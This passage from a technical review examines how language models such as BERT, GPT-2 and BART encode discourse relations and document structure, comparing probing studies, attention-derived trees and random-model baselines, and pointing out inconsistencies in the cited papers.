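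Hewitt and Liang's control task shows the benefit. Using vectors from ELMo's layer 0, which carry no context, a probe got 96.3% of random tags right but only 93.7% of real ones. By accuracy, the random tags look better encoded, but with the online code the real tags took only 173,000 bits, compared with 302,000 for the random tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random task for eight of them, but description length was shorter on the real task for all ten.

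Description length also made layer comparisons more stable than accuracy did. In one run, the first ELMo layer beat the second at part-of-speech tagging by 97.48% to 97.31% accuracy. With a different random seed, the second won by 97.48% to 97.38%. The first layer's description length was clearly better in all five runs.

That stability doesn't extend to every task. Voita and Titov say that their two codes agree, which is true for most tasks but not for relations between two noun phrases, such as a tool and its user. For these, the variational code is shorter for ELMo's first layer (8,000 bits against 8,400), while the online code is shorter for the second (8,600 against 8,800). Accuracy is also higher for the second layer, at 77.0% against 75.2%. This task has only 6,851 training examples and 19 labels, which makes it the most similar to RST relations of all the tasks they tried. For discourse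 too, description length might not show which of two layers is better when their scores are close.

A compression ratio would also need its own baseline. Encoding one of 18 relation labels takes $\log_2 18$, or 4.17 bits, if all labels are treated as equally likely. But the labels are unevenly distributed, and a code based only on their frequencies in the English treebank would take about 3.19 bits per label. A compression ratio of 1.3 would therefore require no information from the hidden states.

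Neither Koto and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues used control tasks or description length. Voita and Titov's closest task to discourse was coreference, where ELMo's first layer scores best under both codes. Researchers still use description length, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). Applying it to the discourse tasks would mostly require training the existing probes on growing portions of the same data.

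### Which vector inside the layer

For each token, nearly all of these studies take only the vector that a layer passes to the next, but the layer computes several others along the way. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) compared eight of them in more than 144,000 linear probing evaluations of image and language models. The eight include the outputs of the attention heads, the feed-forward network's intermediate values, and the vectors after each normalization step, which rescales a vector to a standard size.

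The language part of the study covers nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. It accounts for over 54,000 of the evaluations. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the text tokens and left out special tokens such as [CLS]. They measured each score against the output of the last layer:

$$g(l,m) = \mathrm{acc}(l,m) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{last layer}, \text{output})$$

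where $m$ is the point inside layer $l$. They then compared the best gain from changing only the layer with the best gain from changing both:

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_l\, g(l,\text{output}), \qquad G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{l,m}\, g(l,m)$$

The joint gain can't be smaller, because the joint search covers more options, but choosing the best layer alone recovered only 39.3% of it on average. The most useful point was the second normalization, which comes after attention and just before the feed-forward network. The best combination included this point in eight of the nine models and never included the ordinary layer output.

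These are the average accuracies for four of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Last layer, output | 60% depth, output | 60% depth, second normalization | Best layer and point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

In Llama3 1B, moving from the last layer to 60% depth lowers the score for the ordinary output but raises it for the second normalization. Someone who tested only the ordinary outputs at these two depths would conclude that the last layer is better. Across all nine models, the second normalization at 60% depth recovered 86.0% of the joint gain. Odonnat and colleagues picked this combination after seeing the results on the same models and tasks, so that figure is probably a little too high. Still, the combination beat the last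 layer's output in every model.

The tasks are general text classification, such as sentiment and topic, rather than discourse relations, so the result can't show that 60% is the right depth for nuclearity, even though BERT's peak at layer 8 of 12 is close to it. For discourse tasks too, a layer's score probably depends on where in the layer the probe gets its input.

Pooling may be part of the reason. Normalization mostly changes a vector's length and the scale of its entries, so it adds no information about the text. But when token vectors differ greatly in length, the longest ones dominate an unnormalized average. Normalization makes the tokens count more equally, so Odonnat and colleagues' averages would improve without any change in what the layer encodes.

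Differences in vector scale could affect the comparison between BERT and GPT-2. BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and BART normalize their vectors at the end of every layer. GPT-2 and T5 normalize at the start of each step within a layer, so their layer outputs are mostly unnormalized. Koto and colleagues' probes therefore probably received vectors on a different scale from GPT-2 and T5 than from the other models. GPT-2 and T5 also have two of the three lowest best averages, and a rerun with normalized vectors would show how much of that gap comes from scaling.

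## Probes of discourse relations with and without a connective

When the word "because" is in the text, a probe can often predict the relation from that one word, so any layer that preserves the word will score well. Without a connective, the information has to come from the two clauses. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pretraining Improve Discourse-Aware Translation?*, tested both cases layer by layer. They found that GPT-2 did best at its first layer, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 result from Koto and colleagues.

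### BERT, GPT-2 and BART on the Penn Discourse Treebank

Huang and colleagues froze the three models and trained a two-layer classifier on each of their 12 layers, counting BART's decoder as layers 7 to 12. They took the texts and labels from PDTB 2.0, with 32,535 items for training and 1,928 for testing. They reduced the treebank's 35 labels to 19, one of which covers pairs where the second sentence only adds information about a person or thing in the first.

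No layer of any model reached 0.6 accuracy on the full test set, though BART came closest. BERT and BART peaked at layer 9 and then fell noticeably, while GPT-2 declined steadily after layer 1.

Huang and colleagues took the low scores as a sign that the models capture discourse less well than other linguistic knowledge, but this is hard to tell from the scores alone. Their data follow the standard split described in *The CoNLL-2015 Shared Task on Shallow Discourse Parsing* (Xue, Ng and colleagues, 2015), and the label counts in that paper give a majority baseline of only 0.20. Human annotators also disagree on some relations. When one reviewed another's labels on new texts, using a similar set of senses, they agreed on 91.0% of explicit relations and 80.9% of the others.

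The overall score also mixes easy and hard items. Xue and colleagues count 923 of the 1,928 test items as explicit. A probe that got 80% of those right and 35% of the rest would score 0.57, which looks mediocre even though the probe did quite well on items with a connective.

### The connective and its two arguments

For explicit relations, Huang and colleagues also trained separate probes on the connective's vectors, on the two arguments' vectors without the connective, and on all of them together, after running the whole text through BART. In the library passage, the first probe would receive only the vector for "because", and the second the vectors for the flood and the burst pipe.

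Accuracy was much lower on implicit relations than on explicit ones, whichever vectors the explicit probe received. But in BART, the accuracy curves across layers had the same shape for both, so the peak around layer 9 doesn't seem to depend on having a connective in the text.

Up to layer 11, probes of the connective alone did better than probes of the whole text. The whole text includes the connective, but averaging over many tokens dilutes the connective's vector.

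In BART's decoder, the connective's score falls sharply from layer to layer while the arguments' score rises, overtaking it at layer 11. The fall fits what Voita and colleagues found in models trained on next-word prediction, where information about the current word fades as the model moves towards predicting the next one. At "because", BART's decoder has to predict "a", so keeping "because" easy to decode there has little benefit. If the probing code had shifted the tokens by one place, as may have happened in Koto and colleagues' segmentation task, the connective should have become easier to decode towards the top layers.

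The rise in the arguments is harder to interpret because BART had processed the connective before the probe received the arguments' vectors. In the decoder, tokens after "because" can attend to it directly, and earlier tokens can get the same information through the encoder. BART may only have copied the connective's meaning into the surrounding tokens, or it may also have encoded the causal relation between burst pipes and floods. This experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

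The obvious control is to delete the connective before running the model, but this can change the relation. *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?* (Liu, Wan and Strube, 2024) describes a passage in which a bank's stock plummeted, "then" management recommended suspending dividends. The treebank's label is temporal because of "then", but without that word the two events look like cause and effect.

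Liu and colleagues removed the connectives from 100 explicit examples and asked two trained students to label them again. The new label differed from the original in 37 cases. They also trained a RoBERTa classifier on arguments alone and compared its predictions with and without connectives. About 30% of predictions changed for explicit items, compared with about 5% for implicit items, for which annotators had supplied the connectives. A probe that receives only the arguments will therefore miss many explicit labels even if the model encodes discourse relations well. Implicit items are a fairer test because their labels never depended on a connective in the text.

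Chen and colleagues did remove the connectives in DiscoEval. With BERT's vectors, their linear classifier got 41.9% of explicit relations and 42.4% of implicit ones right, so the explicit relations were no longer easier to classify. The comparison with Huang and colleagues is loose because BERT processed each sentence separately in DiscoEval and the label sets differed slightly. Still, it suggests that explicit relations are easier to decode mainly because of the connective, rather than because writers use connectives where the relation is already obvious.

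Some relations are signalled by a phrase other than a connective, such as "one reason is". Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on these was about as low as on implicit relations, even though such a phrase makes the relation clear to any reader. This result is tentative because the standard test set contains only 19 such items, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by five percentage points. The training set also has just 524, and the phrases vary much more than connectives do.

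### Inconsistencies in the published account

Some of the details don't fit together. According to Huang and colleagues, BART's score on the whole text rises throughout the encoder, and the curve for explicit items has the same trend. They also write that the scores for the connective and for the arguments both decline as the encoder gets deeper. If the connective has $n_C$ tokens with average vector $x_C$, and the arguments have $n_A$ tokens with average vector $x_A$, the average for the whole text is

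$$x = \frac{n_C\,x_C + n_A\,x_A}{n_C + n_A}$$

Usually $n_A$ is much larger than $n_C$, so the whole-text vector is close to the arguments' vector. It would be surprising if the combination became more informative across the whole encoder while both parts became less so, and a slip in the wording seems more likely. Such a change is possible, though, because a connective like "since" can signal time or reason, and the arguments may show which is meant.

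The peak's position is also slightly unclear. Huang and colleagues describe a gradual increase over layers 7 to 10, but they name layer 9 as BART's best and report a significant decline after it. The peak could be at layer 9 or layer 10, and the difference between them may be tiny.

A more serious problem concerns the number of explicit items:

| Split | All items, both sources | Explicit, Huang and colleagues | Explicit, Xue and colleagues |
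|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 32,535 | 18,459 | 14,722 |
| Development | 1,436 | 812 | 680 |
| Test | 1,928 | 1,090 | 923 |

The totals match exactly, but the counts of explicit relations don't. *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 2.0* (Prasad, Lee and colleagues, 2008) lists 18,459 explicit relations in the entire corpus, while the three counts from Huang and colleagues add up to 20,361.

This could just be a mistake in a table. But if the explicit probes trained on all 18,459 relations, their training data included the test items, and their scores would be too high. That would affect the comparison between explicit and implicit relations and the levels of the connective and argument curves, but not the results on the full dataset.

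Huang and colleagues also list "no relation" among their labels, but that label probably had no examples, because Xue and colleagues excluded those pairs from the split and the totals are too small to include them.

### GPT-2 at layer 1 or layer 7

The two studies roughly agree on BERT, whose relation score in Koto and colleagues' data is highest at layers 7 to 9. They disagree less about BART than they appear to. Koto and colleagues favoured the encoder mostly because of segmentation, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. On relations alone, layer 9 tied with BART's best encoder layers, so both sets of results are compatible with a peak at layer 9.

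GPT-2 is the real conflict. These are the main differences between the probes:

| | Huang and colleagues | Koto and colleagues, relation | Koto and colleagues, connective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connective in the input | Yes, in explicit items | Yes, where the writer used one | No, it is the label |
| Labels | 19, from the PDTB | 18, from RST | 15 connectives |
| Spans | Mostly clauses and sentences | From a clause to several paragraphs | Clauses and sentences |
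| Pooling | Apparently one average over all tokens | One average per span, joined | One average per span, joined |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | Highest score | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2, best layer | 1 | 7 (0.60) | 6–7 (0.52) |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | Lowest part of the curve | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The probe may be relying on the connective. At layer 1, GPT-2's vector for "because" is still close to the starting vector for that word, so a probe can recognize it easily. Later layers gradually replace it with a prediction of the next word. A probe that relies on connectives should therefore score highest at the lowest layer and decline from there, as this one did. In Koto and colleagues' connective task, where the connective is missing, GPT-2's score improves up to the middle layers.

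This can't be the whole explanation, because the RST texts also contain their connectives and GPT-2 still peaks at layer 7 on them. But connectives probably help less on RST. About half of the English pairs are labeled elaboration or attribution, which don't need a connective. RST spans can also be much longer, so a single connective has less effect on the span's average.

Pooling may matter just as much. A single average over both spans makes them harder to compare than one average per span does. The PDTB labels "reason" and "result", for example, differ in whether the cause comes second or first. A probe that can't easily compare the spans has to rely more on individual words, which are easiest to identify in the early layers.

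BERT and BART received the same connectives and still peaked at layer 9. So the connective and the pooling can't produce an early peak on their own. Some property of GPT-2 must also contribute, most likely its training on next-word prediction. BART's decoder partly shares that property, but it can recover earlier words through the encoder.

The most useful evidence would be GPT-2's curve on implicit items alone. If it also declined from layer 1, the connective could not be responsible for the decline. Huang and colleagues plotted results for each type of relation but discussed only how high the scores were, not how GPT-2's implicit curve changed with depth. Rerunning GPT-2 on their data with one average per span, and no other changes, would also help. Until someone does this, the layer-1 peak is better evidence of where GPT-2 keeps the identity of connectives than of where it encodes discourse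 relations in general.

### A check with machine translation

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the best probing layers were useful for another task. They built systems to translate TED talks from Chinese into English, with the previous Chinese sentence as context. They initialized the encoder with BERT, the decoder with GPT-2, and both with BART. In one experiment, they updated only layer 1, 6, 9 or 12 of the pretrained model and froze its other layers.

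The table gives the results in BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Updated layer | BERT | BART | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | 5.27 | 4.52 |
| 6 | 4.89 | 5.46 | 3.69 |
| 9 | 5.04 | 6.03 | 3.51 |
| 12 | 4.84 | 5.66 | 3.37 |
| All | 5.67 | 6.53 | 4.60 |

For each of the three models, the best of the four layers for translation is also the one where the probe did best. If the best layer were chosen at random from the four, all three would match one time in 64. Two other translation measures give the same result, except that BERT's layers 9 and 12 tie on one of them. They score the same translations, though, so they add little independent evidence.

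All the translations are very poor. Those from the single-layer systems need between 84 and 89 edits per 100 words to match the human version. One reason is that these were English models, so BERT and BART had to encode Chinese, which was almost absent from their training data. A multilingual BERT reached 12.90 BLEU in the main experiment, about twice the score of any English model. At 5 BLEU, the systems were getting many basic words wrong, so their scores probably did not depend much on relations such as cause and contrast.

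For BERT, layer 9 beats the next best layer by 0.15 BLEU, and Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs. BERT's probing peak also came from English text, so it isn't clear why that layer should encode relations well when the input is Chinese. BART's gain of 0.76 from layer 1 to layer 9 is more convincing, but layer 1 is in the encoder and layer 9 is in the decoder. A decoder layer is about a third larger because it has an extra set of attention weights, so training had more weights to adjust. The decoder also produces the English output. Comparing layers 9 and 12 is fairer because both are in the decoder, and the gain there is 0.37.

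GPT-2's fall from 4.52 to 3.37 is the largest effect, and updating layer 1 alone worked almost as well as updating everything. This may have little to do with discourse, because GPT-2 had to adapt to an encoder that started from random weights, and a change in the first layer can influence all later layers.

The translation results agree with the probes, but they only weakly support the claim that the best layers help because they encode discourse relations. BLEU doesn't measure relations separately. Counting how often each system translated "because" or "but" correctly would have been much more informative, as would testing layers 8 and 10.

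### Choosing connectives in controlled sentences

A connective may have little effect on a model's behaviour even if a probe can decode it perfectly. In *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021) tested behaviour instead of hidden states. They masked a connective and checked which word BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT gave the highest probability in its place. They didn't train a classifier, so the results depended only on what the models had learned in pretraining.

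The first experiment used 17,476 explicit examples from the PDTB and 66 possible connectives. The models did fairly well, with accuracies from 0.42 to 0.66, but BERT and RoBERTa often defaulted to "and". BERT-base got 73% of conjunction relations right but only 20% of result relations, which words like "so" or "therefore" signal.

The next test used 30 pairs of nearly identical passages, adapted from a psychology experiment. In one pair, Mr. Brown wants new glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. "Therefore" fits if he then heads for the optician, and "however" fits if he heads for the shoe store. A model passed a pair only if it ranked the right kind of connective higher in both versions.

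Pandia and colleagues also tested models on the common assumption that "and" means "and then". One example says that Maggie did the paperwork by hand and the company bought new computers. If "which is to say" follows, a model should prefer "before" as the link between the two events. If "in fact" follows, correcting the assumption, it should prefer "after". There were 160 of these pairs, and a model choosing at random would pass about 25% of pairs in either test.

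| Model | PDTB connectives | "However" passages | "Therefore" passages | Both in a pair | Both "and then" versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.08 |
| BERT-large | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.18 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| ALBERT-base | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

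BERT-base scored 73% on the "however" passages but passed none of the pairs. It gave the same kind of answer to both versions of every pair, whether Mr. Brown went to the optician or the shoe store. ALBERT-xxlarge passed nine of the 30 pairs, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

In Koto and colleagues' probes, a classifier using BERT-base's hidden states chose the right connective 59% of the time. Pandia and colleagues' results suggest that much of this accuracy could come from wording, since BERT failed when the wording in each pair was almost the same. They didn't probe any layers, so the relation might still have been decodable from BERT's hidden states without affecting its choice of word. To check that, researchers have to change the hidden states, for example so that a model treats "so" as "yet".

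A model that understands connectives can still fail these tests if it doesn't know, for example, that opticians sell glasses. *WUGNECTIVES (2025)* notes that most work of this kind requires such knowledge of the world. Pandia and colleagues also didn't measure how well people do on the adapted passages, and the phrasing of the "and then" test is awkward enough that some people might hesitate too. All eight models were small by current standards, with at most 355 million parameters. Pandia and colleagues left out GPT-2 and BART because they wanted models that use the text on both sides of the gap.

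## Whole-document evidence: rhetorical features and trees read from attention

Most of the probes described so far worked on a pair of spans or a short passage. But RST gives a whole document a single tree, and a model could encode relations between neighbouring clauses well while encoding little about how the document fits together. To look for this larger structure, some researchers trained probes to predict a summary of the tree from a layer's hidden states, and others built whole trees from attention weights without training a probe. Neither method locates discourse at layers 7 to 9, where the pairwise probes of BERT located it.

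### Twenty-four features of a tree

Zhu and colleagues described each tree with 24 numbers. Eighteen are for how often each relation occurs, and two are the mean and variance of EDU length. The other four describe the tree's shape, using the mean and variance of node depth and of a version of depth that counts only right-hand branches.

Because the RST Discourse Treebank has only 385 documents, 50,000 IMDb film reviews were parsed automatically. Removing 1,977 reviews with malformed trees and then all those over 512 tokens left 40,833. The six models, each with 12 layers, were BERT, multilingual BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, XLNet and XLM, a masked-word model with 2,048-dimensional hidden states.

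For a review of $L$ tokens, a layer's hidden states form a matrix $X$ with $L$ rows and $D$ columns. The probe shortens each row to $d$ numbers with a matrix $W_d$ and then multiplies the result by itself:

$$A = (XW_d)^T(XW_d)$$

$A$ has $d \times d$ entries however long the review is. The probe writes these entries out as one vector $\tilde{A}$ and predicts the $m$ features $v$ with a second matrix, $W_p$. Training minimizes the average squared error per feature:

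$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_p^T\tilde{A} - v\rVert^2$$

Zhu and colleagues set $d$ to 10 to keep the probe small. Without compression, $W_p$ would need $768^2$ weights for each of the 24 features, about 14 million in total. With ten dimensions, the two matrices together have only 10,080 weights, but ten directions have to be enough for all 24 features.

In BERT, multilingual BERT and RoBERTa, the error was nearly the same at every layer except the first and last, where it was higher. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the lower layers did slightly better on EDU length and relation counts, and layers 2 to 6 did best on tree shape. XLM's results varied too irregularly across layers to show a trend. Zhu and colleagues blamed the weaker results on GPT-2's causal mask and XLNet's training on shuffled word orders.

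### What random word vectors already predict

The flat curves could mean that BERT encodes document structure at every depth, or that the probe mostly relied on something simpler. Baselines without context point towards the second explanation. Zhu and colleagues gave the probe FastText and GloVe vectors, which stay the same wherever a word occurs, and then a random vector for each word in the vocabulary.

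| Vectors | All features | EDU length | Relation counts | Tree shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.6987 | 0.7215 | 0.6911 | 0.6889 |
| GloVe | 0.7204 | 0.7142 | 0.7166 | 0.6942 |
| Random vector per word | 0.7238 | 0.7365 | 0.7077 | 0.7034 |

Every feature was scaled to a variance of 1, so always predicting the average would give an error of 1. Random vectors explained about 28% of the variance, and FastText only 30%. BERT and its relatives beat all three baselines at almost every layer, but some layers of GPT-2, XLM and XLNet did worse than random vectors.

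Zhu and colleagues also report a much weaker baseline, which guesses the average plus a little noise. They evidently calculated its errors, 6,799 for tree shape and 128.9 for EDU length, before scaling the features, because the unscaled standard deviations they published give almost the same values, 6,798 and 129.0. Every other result would look excellent next to errors that large, but the right comparison is with an error of about 1.

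Random vectors may do this well because the probe can detect a review's length. If $z_i$ is the shortened vector of token $i$, each entry of $A$ is a sum over tokens:

$$A_{ab} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} z_{ia}\,z_{ib}$$

This sum isn't divided by $L$, so repeating a review word for word would double every entry. Longer reviews also have more EDUs, and a binary tree has one fewer relation than it has EDUs. A probe that only estimated length could therefore partly predict the relation counts, and probably the tree's depth too. Common words such as "but" would help predict the rest. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a baseline that received only the review's length.

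The products in $A$ also magnify differences in scale, since doubling a vector's length quadruples its contribution. This could hurt GPT-2's results, because its layer outputs are mostly unnormalized. GPT-2's hidden states surely contain enough information to identify common words, so when they do worse than random word vectors, the probe is the most likely cause. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that a model can't have a negative rhetorical capacity, so a negative score shows only that the probe failed to detect the features.

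The labels are noisy as well. According to Zhu and colleagues, humans get 65.8% of relations right and the parsers of the time slightly over 60%. Their parser was also trained on Wall Street Journal articles, and it made mistakes on informal film reviews. It split "i wish i" from "could live in big rock candy mountain" in one review and treated the interjection "well" as a summary in another.

These errors aren't entirely random, because the parser relies on cues such as punctuation and particular words. A probe can learn patterns in the parser's errors along with the structure of the text, and layers that preserve those cues will do well. The researchers repeated the experiment on the treebank's news articles and found lower errors and a similar ranking of models. But they published only the results for an average of all the layers, so the layer curves come only from the film reviews. The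 news experiment also had at most 385 documents, which is few for 10,080 weights.

### From attention weights to a tree

Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, did not train a probe, which avoided the problem of what a probe itself learns. They assumed that if an attention head links two EDUs strongly, the EDUs belong close together in the tree. The idea came from Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2021), who had tried it on summarization models in *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers*.

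They examined all 144 attention heads of BERT-base and the 192 heads in the encoder of BART-large, which has 12 encoder layers. For each head, the procedure was as follows:

1. Split the document into overlapping windows of the model's maximum length, 512 tokens for BERT, moving forward one token at a time. A document of 700 tokens gives 189 windows.
2. Run the model on each window and record the head's attention weights between tokens.
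3. Add up the weights for each pair of tokens and divide by the number of windows that contained both.
4. Average these weights over the tokens of each pair of EDUs, which gives one small matrix for the document.
5. Use an algorithm to find the tree with the highest total score.

Tokens too far apart to share a window have no attention weight between them, so the method provides no direct evidence about the longest links in long documents.

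For step 5, the CKY algorithm builds a constituency tree, the kind that RST uses, while the Eisner algorithm builds a dependency tree with no crossing links. Every EDU in the dependency tree except the root depends on one other EDU, called its head (not an attention head). Researchers can convert an RST tree into a dependency tree by following nuclearity, so that the central unit of a satellite depends on the central unit of its nucleus.

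The library passage without the burst pipe works as an example:

1. The basement of the library flooded.
2. Although the water reached the shelves,
3. the oldest maps survived.

In the RST tree, units 2 and 3 join first, and unit 1 then joins the pair. In the dependency tree, unit 3 depends on unit 1, and unit 2 depends on unit 3. Suppose that an attention head gives the following average weights, invented here and multiplied by 100:

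| | To unit 1 | To unit 2 | To unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unit 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| From unit 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| From unit 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

CKY starts by giving each unit the total attention it receives, which is the sum of its column: 11, 8 and 10. It then fills in longer spans. The score of a span from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \max_{i \le k < j}\Big[P_{ik} + P_{(k+1)j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{avg}(A_{i:k,\,(k+1):j}) + \mathrm{avg}(A_{(k+1):j,\,i:k})\big)\Big]$$

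Here $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, and $k$ is the last unit of the left part. The two averages measure the attention from each part to the other.

- Units 1 and 2: 11 + 8 + (1 + 2)/2 = 20.5
- Units 2 and 3: 8 + 10 + (6 + 3)/2 = 22.5
- Unit 1 with the pair 2–3: 11 + 22.5 + (1.5 + 3)/2 = 35.75
- The pair 1–2 with unit 3: 20.5 + 10 + (4 + 3.5)/2 = 34.25

The third score is higher than the fourth, so CKY correctly joins the "although" clause to the maps first. Xiao and colleagues print the formula with the whole sum halved. This is probably a misprint, because with three units the attention between them would then cancel out and only the column totals of units 1 and 3 would matter. Both versions give the same tree in this example.

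The Eisner algorithm scores each dependency by the attention from the dependent unit to its head. Three units have seven possible trees without crossing links. The best tree has unit 1 as its root, with unit 3 attached to unit 1 (score 4) and unit 2 attached to unit 3 (score 6), for a total of 10. The second-best tree has unit 3 as its root and scores 8. A chain, with each unit attached to the one before, scores 5.

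### How good the trees are

Huber and Carenini compared their trees with human-annotated trees for the treebank's 38 test documents. The span score measures how many joined spans match, and the dependency score is the percentage of correct links.

| Source of the tree | Spans | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best attention head | 35.7 | 45.3 |
| BERT, median attention head | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| BART encoder, best attention head | 39.1 | 41.7 |
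| Randomly initialized BERT, best attention head | 25.5 | 13.3 |
| Randomly initialized BERT, median attention head | 23.4 | 10.3 |
| Right-branching tree, or simple chain | 9.3 | 40.4 |
| Supervised parser from 2017 | 72.0 | 71.2 |

Parsers have improved since then. *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) reports a best span score of 79.5 on this treebank when the EDU boundaries are given.

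Attention heads with good span scores were mostly in higher layers, while those with good dependency scores were scattered throughout the models. This was true for news and for GUM, a treebank with 12 genres. After the models were fine-tuned for other tasks, largely the same heads produced the best trees. But fine-tuning started from the same pretrained weights, so this mostly shows that fine-tuning changed those heads little.

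The main weakness is that Huber and Carenini used the human trees to choose the best of 144 attention heads, then reported its score on the same documents, so that score is partly luck. They chose the randomly initialized BERT's best head in the same way, and it beat that model's median head by only 2.1 points for spans and 3.0 for dependencies. Luck of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain BERT's 10-point lead on spans. But someone without human trees wouldn't know which head to use, and BERT's median head is only 3.6 points better than the random model's.

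The dependency result is less impressive, since the best head beats a simple chain by only 4.9 points. Huber and Carenini found that the dependency trees from BERT and BART mostly resembled chains. A head that attends only to nearby text could produce such a tree. Heads like that might occur in any layer, which would explain why the good heads were scattered.

A different method has the same difficulty with chains. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, masked one EDU, then masked a second one as well, and measured how far BERT's vector for the first moved:

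$$f(e_i, e_j) = \lVert H(D \setminus \{e_i\})_i - H(D \setminus \{e_i, e_j\})_i \rVert$$

Here $D$ is the document and $H(\cdot)_i$ is the average of BERT's output vectors at the position of EDU $i$. On scientific abstracts, 34% of the dependencies in the resulting trees were correct, compared with 6% for a randomly initialized BERT and 41.5% for a chain. Wu and colleagues call this type of result a lower bound, since BERT need not organize information the way linguists do.

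The span scores also have a simple explanation, even though right-branching trees do so badly on them. In the treebank, the EDUs of a sentence usually form a complete subtree, so keeping sentences intact raises the score. Xiao and colleagues ran CKY on random matrices and got a span score of 58.6, or 74.1 when they prevented it from joining parts of different sentences. These scores use a more generous measure and need converting. *RST-style Discourse Parsing Guided by Document-level Content Structures* (2023) gives scores for the same parsers on both measures: 65.1 becomes 82.6, and 75.4 becomes 87.7. The generous score is 50 plus half the strict one, so the random trees would score about 17 on the strict measure without sentence boundaries and 48 with them.

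Even allowing for differences in the test documents, BERT's best head, at 35.7, scores lower than random trees that respect sentence boundaries. Much of its advantage could come from grouping EDUs of the same sentence, perhaps using full stops. The higher layers might then keep attention within sentences more than they encode how paragraphs relate. Scoring only the spans longer than a sentence would test this.

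### The randomly initialized baseline

A randomly initialized model has BERT's architecture but no training. It can still do better than chance, because different words have different starting vectors and the random layers preserve some of that information. BERT's gain over such a model is therefore better evidence of learned structure than its gain over chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how much the choice matters. The title refers to a brain-scan experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead fish. The study trained linear probes on BERT and on 100 random versions of it. If $T$ is the trained model's score and $T_b$ is the score of random version $b$ out of $B$, the chance of seeing so high a score without training is estimated as

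$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Every layer of BERT did much better than chance on the sentiment of IMDb reviews, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem with a method that splits hidden states into separate features and generates explanations of them. The explanations scored about as well for random models as for trained ones.

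Huber and Carenini appear to have used only one random version of each model, and with $B = 1$ the lowest possible $\hat{p}$ is 0.5. The 10-point gap is probably real, since none of the 144 random heads came close, but more random versions would make this more certain. Zhu and colleagues used random word vectors instead, which removes the transformer altogether, so their test doesn't show what untrained layers would add or lose at each depth.

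### Choosing attention heads for dialogue

Li, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, looked for a way to choose an attention head without human-annotated trees. They used BART-large and a corpus of chats between players of an online game, averaging 11 EDUs per dialogue. They built dependency trees with the Eisner algorithm, but allowed an EDU to depend only on an earlier one, because speakers can't respond to something nobody has said yet.

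Their measure, dependency attention support (DAS), is the average weight of the links in the chosen tree $T$:

$$\mathrm{DAS}(T) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{(i,j) \in T} A_{ij}$$

In the library example, the rule about earlier units would prevent unit 2 from depending on unit 3. The best remaining tree attaches both later units to unit 1, with weights of 2 and 4, so its DAS is 3. Li and colleagues computed DAS for every attention head, then chose either the head with the highest average over all dialogues or the highest-scoring head for each dialogue. They also tried choosing heads using 10, 30 or 50 labelled dialogues.

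The table gives F1 scores for the original BART and for a version fine-tuned to put shuffled dialogues from the same corpus back in order.

| How the tree was chosen | BART | BART, fine-tuned on ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Attach every EDU to the previous one | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Highest DAS over all dialogues | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| Highest DAS in each dialogue | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Best head on 10 labelled dialogues | 57.0 | 57.1 |
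| Best head on 50 labelled dialogues | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| Best head on the test set | 57.6 | 59.5 |

Without labels, the best result beats the simple rule by 0.4 points, or four or five links in a test set of about 1,100. Fifty labelled dialogues help more, but supervised parsers reach 73.8. The fine-tuned model has one clear advantage over the rule, which can't find links between EDUs that aren't adjacent. The model finds 20% of these links, and 44% of the non-adjacent links it predicts are correct.

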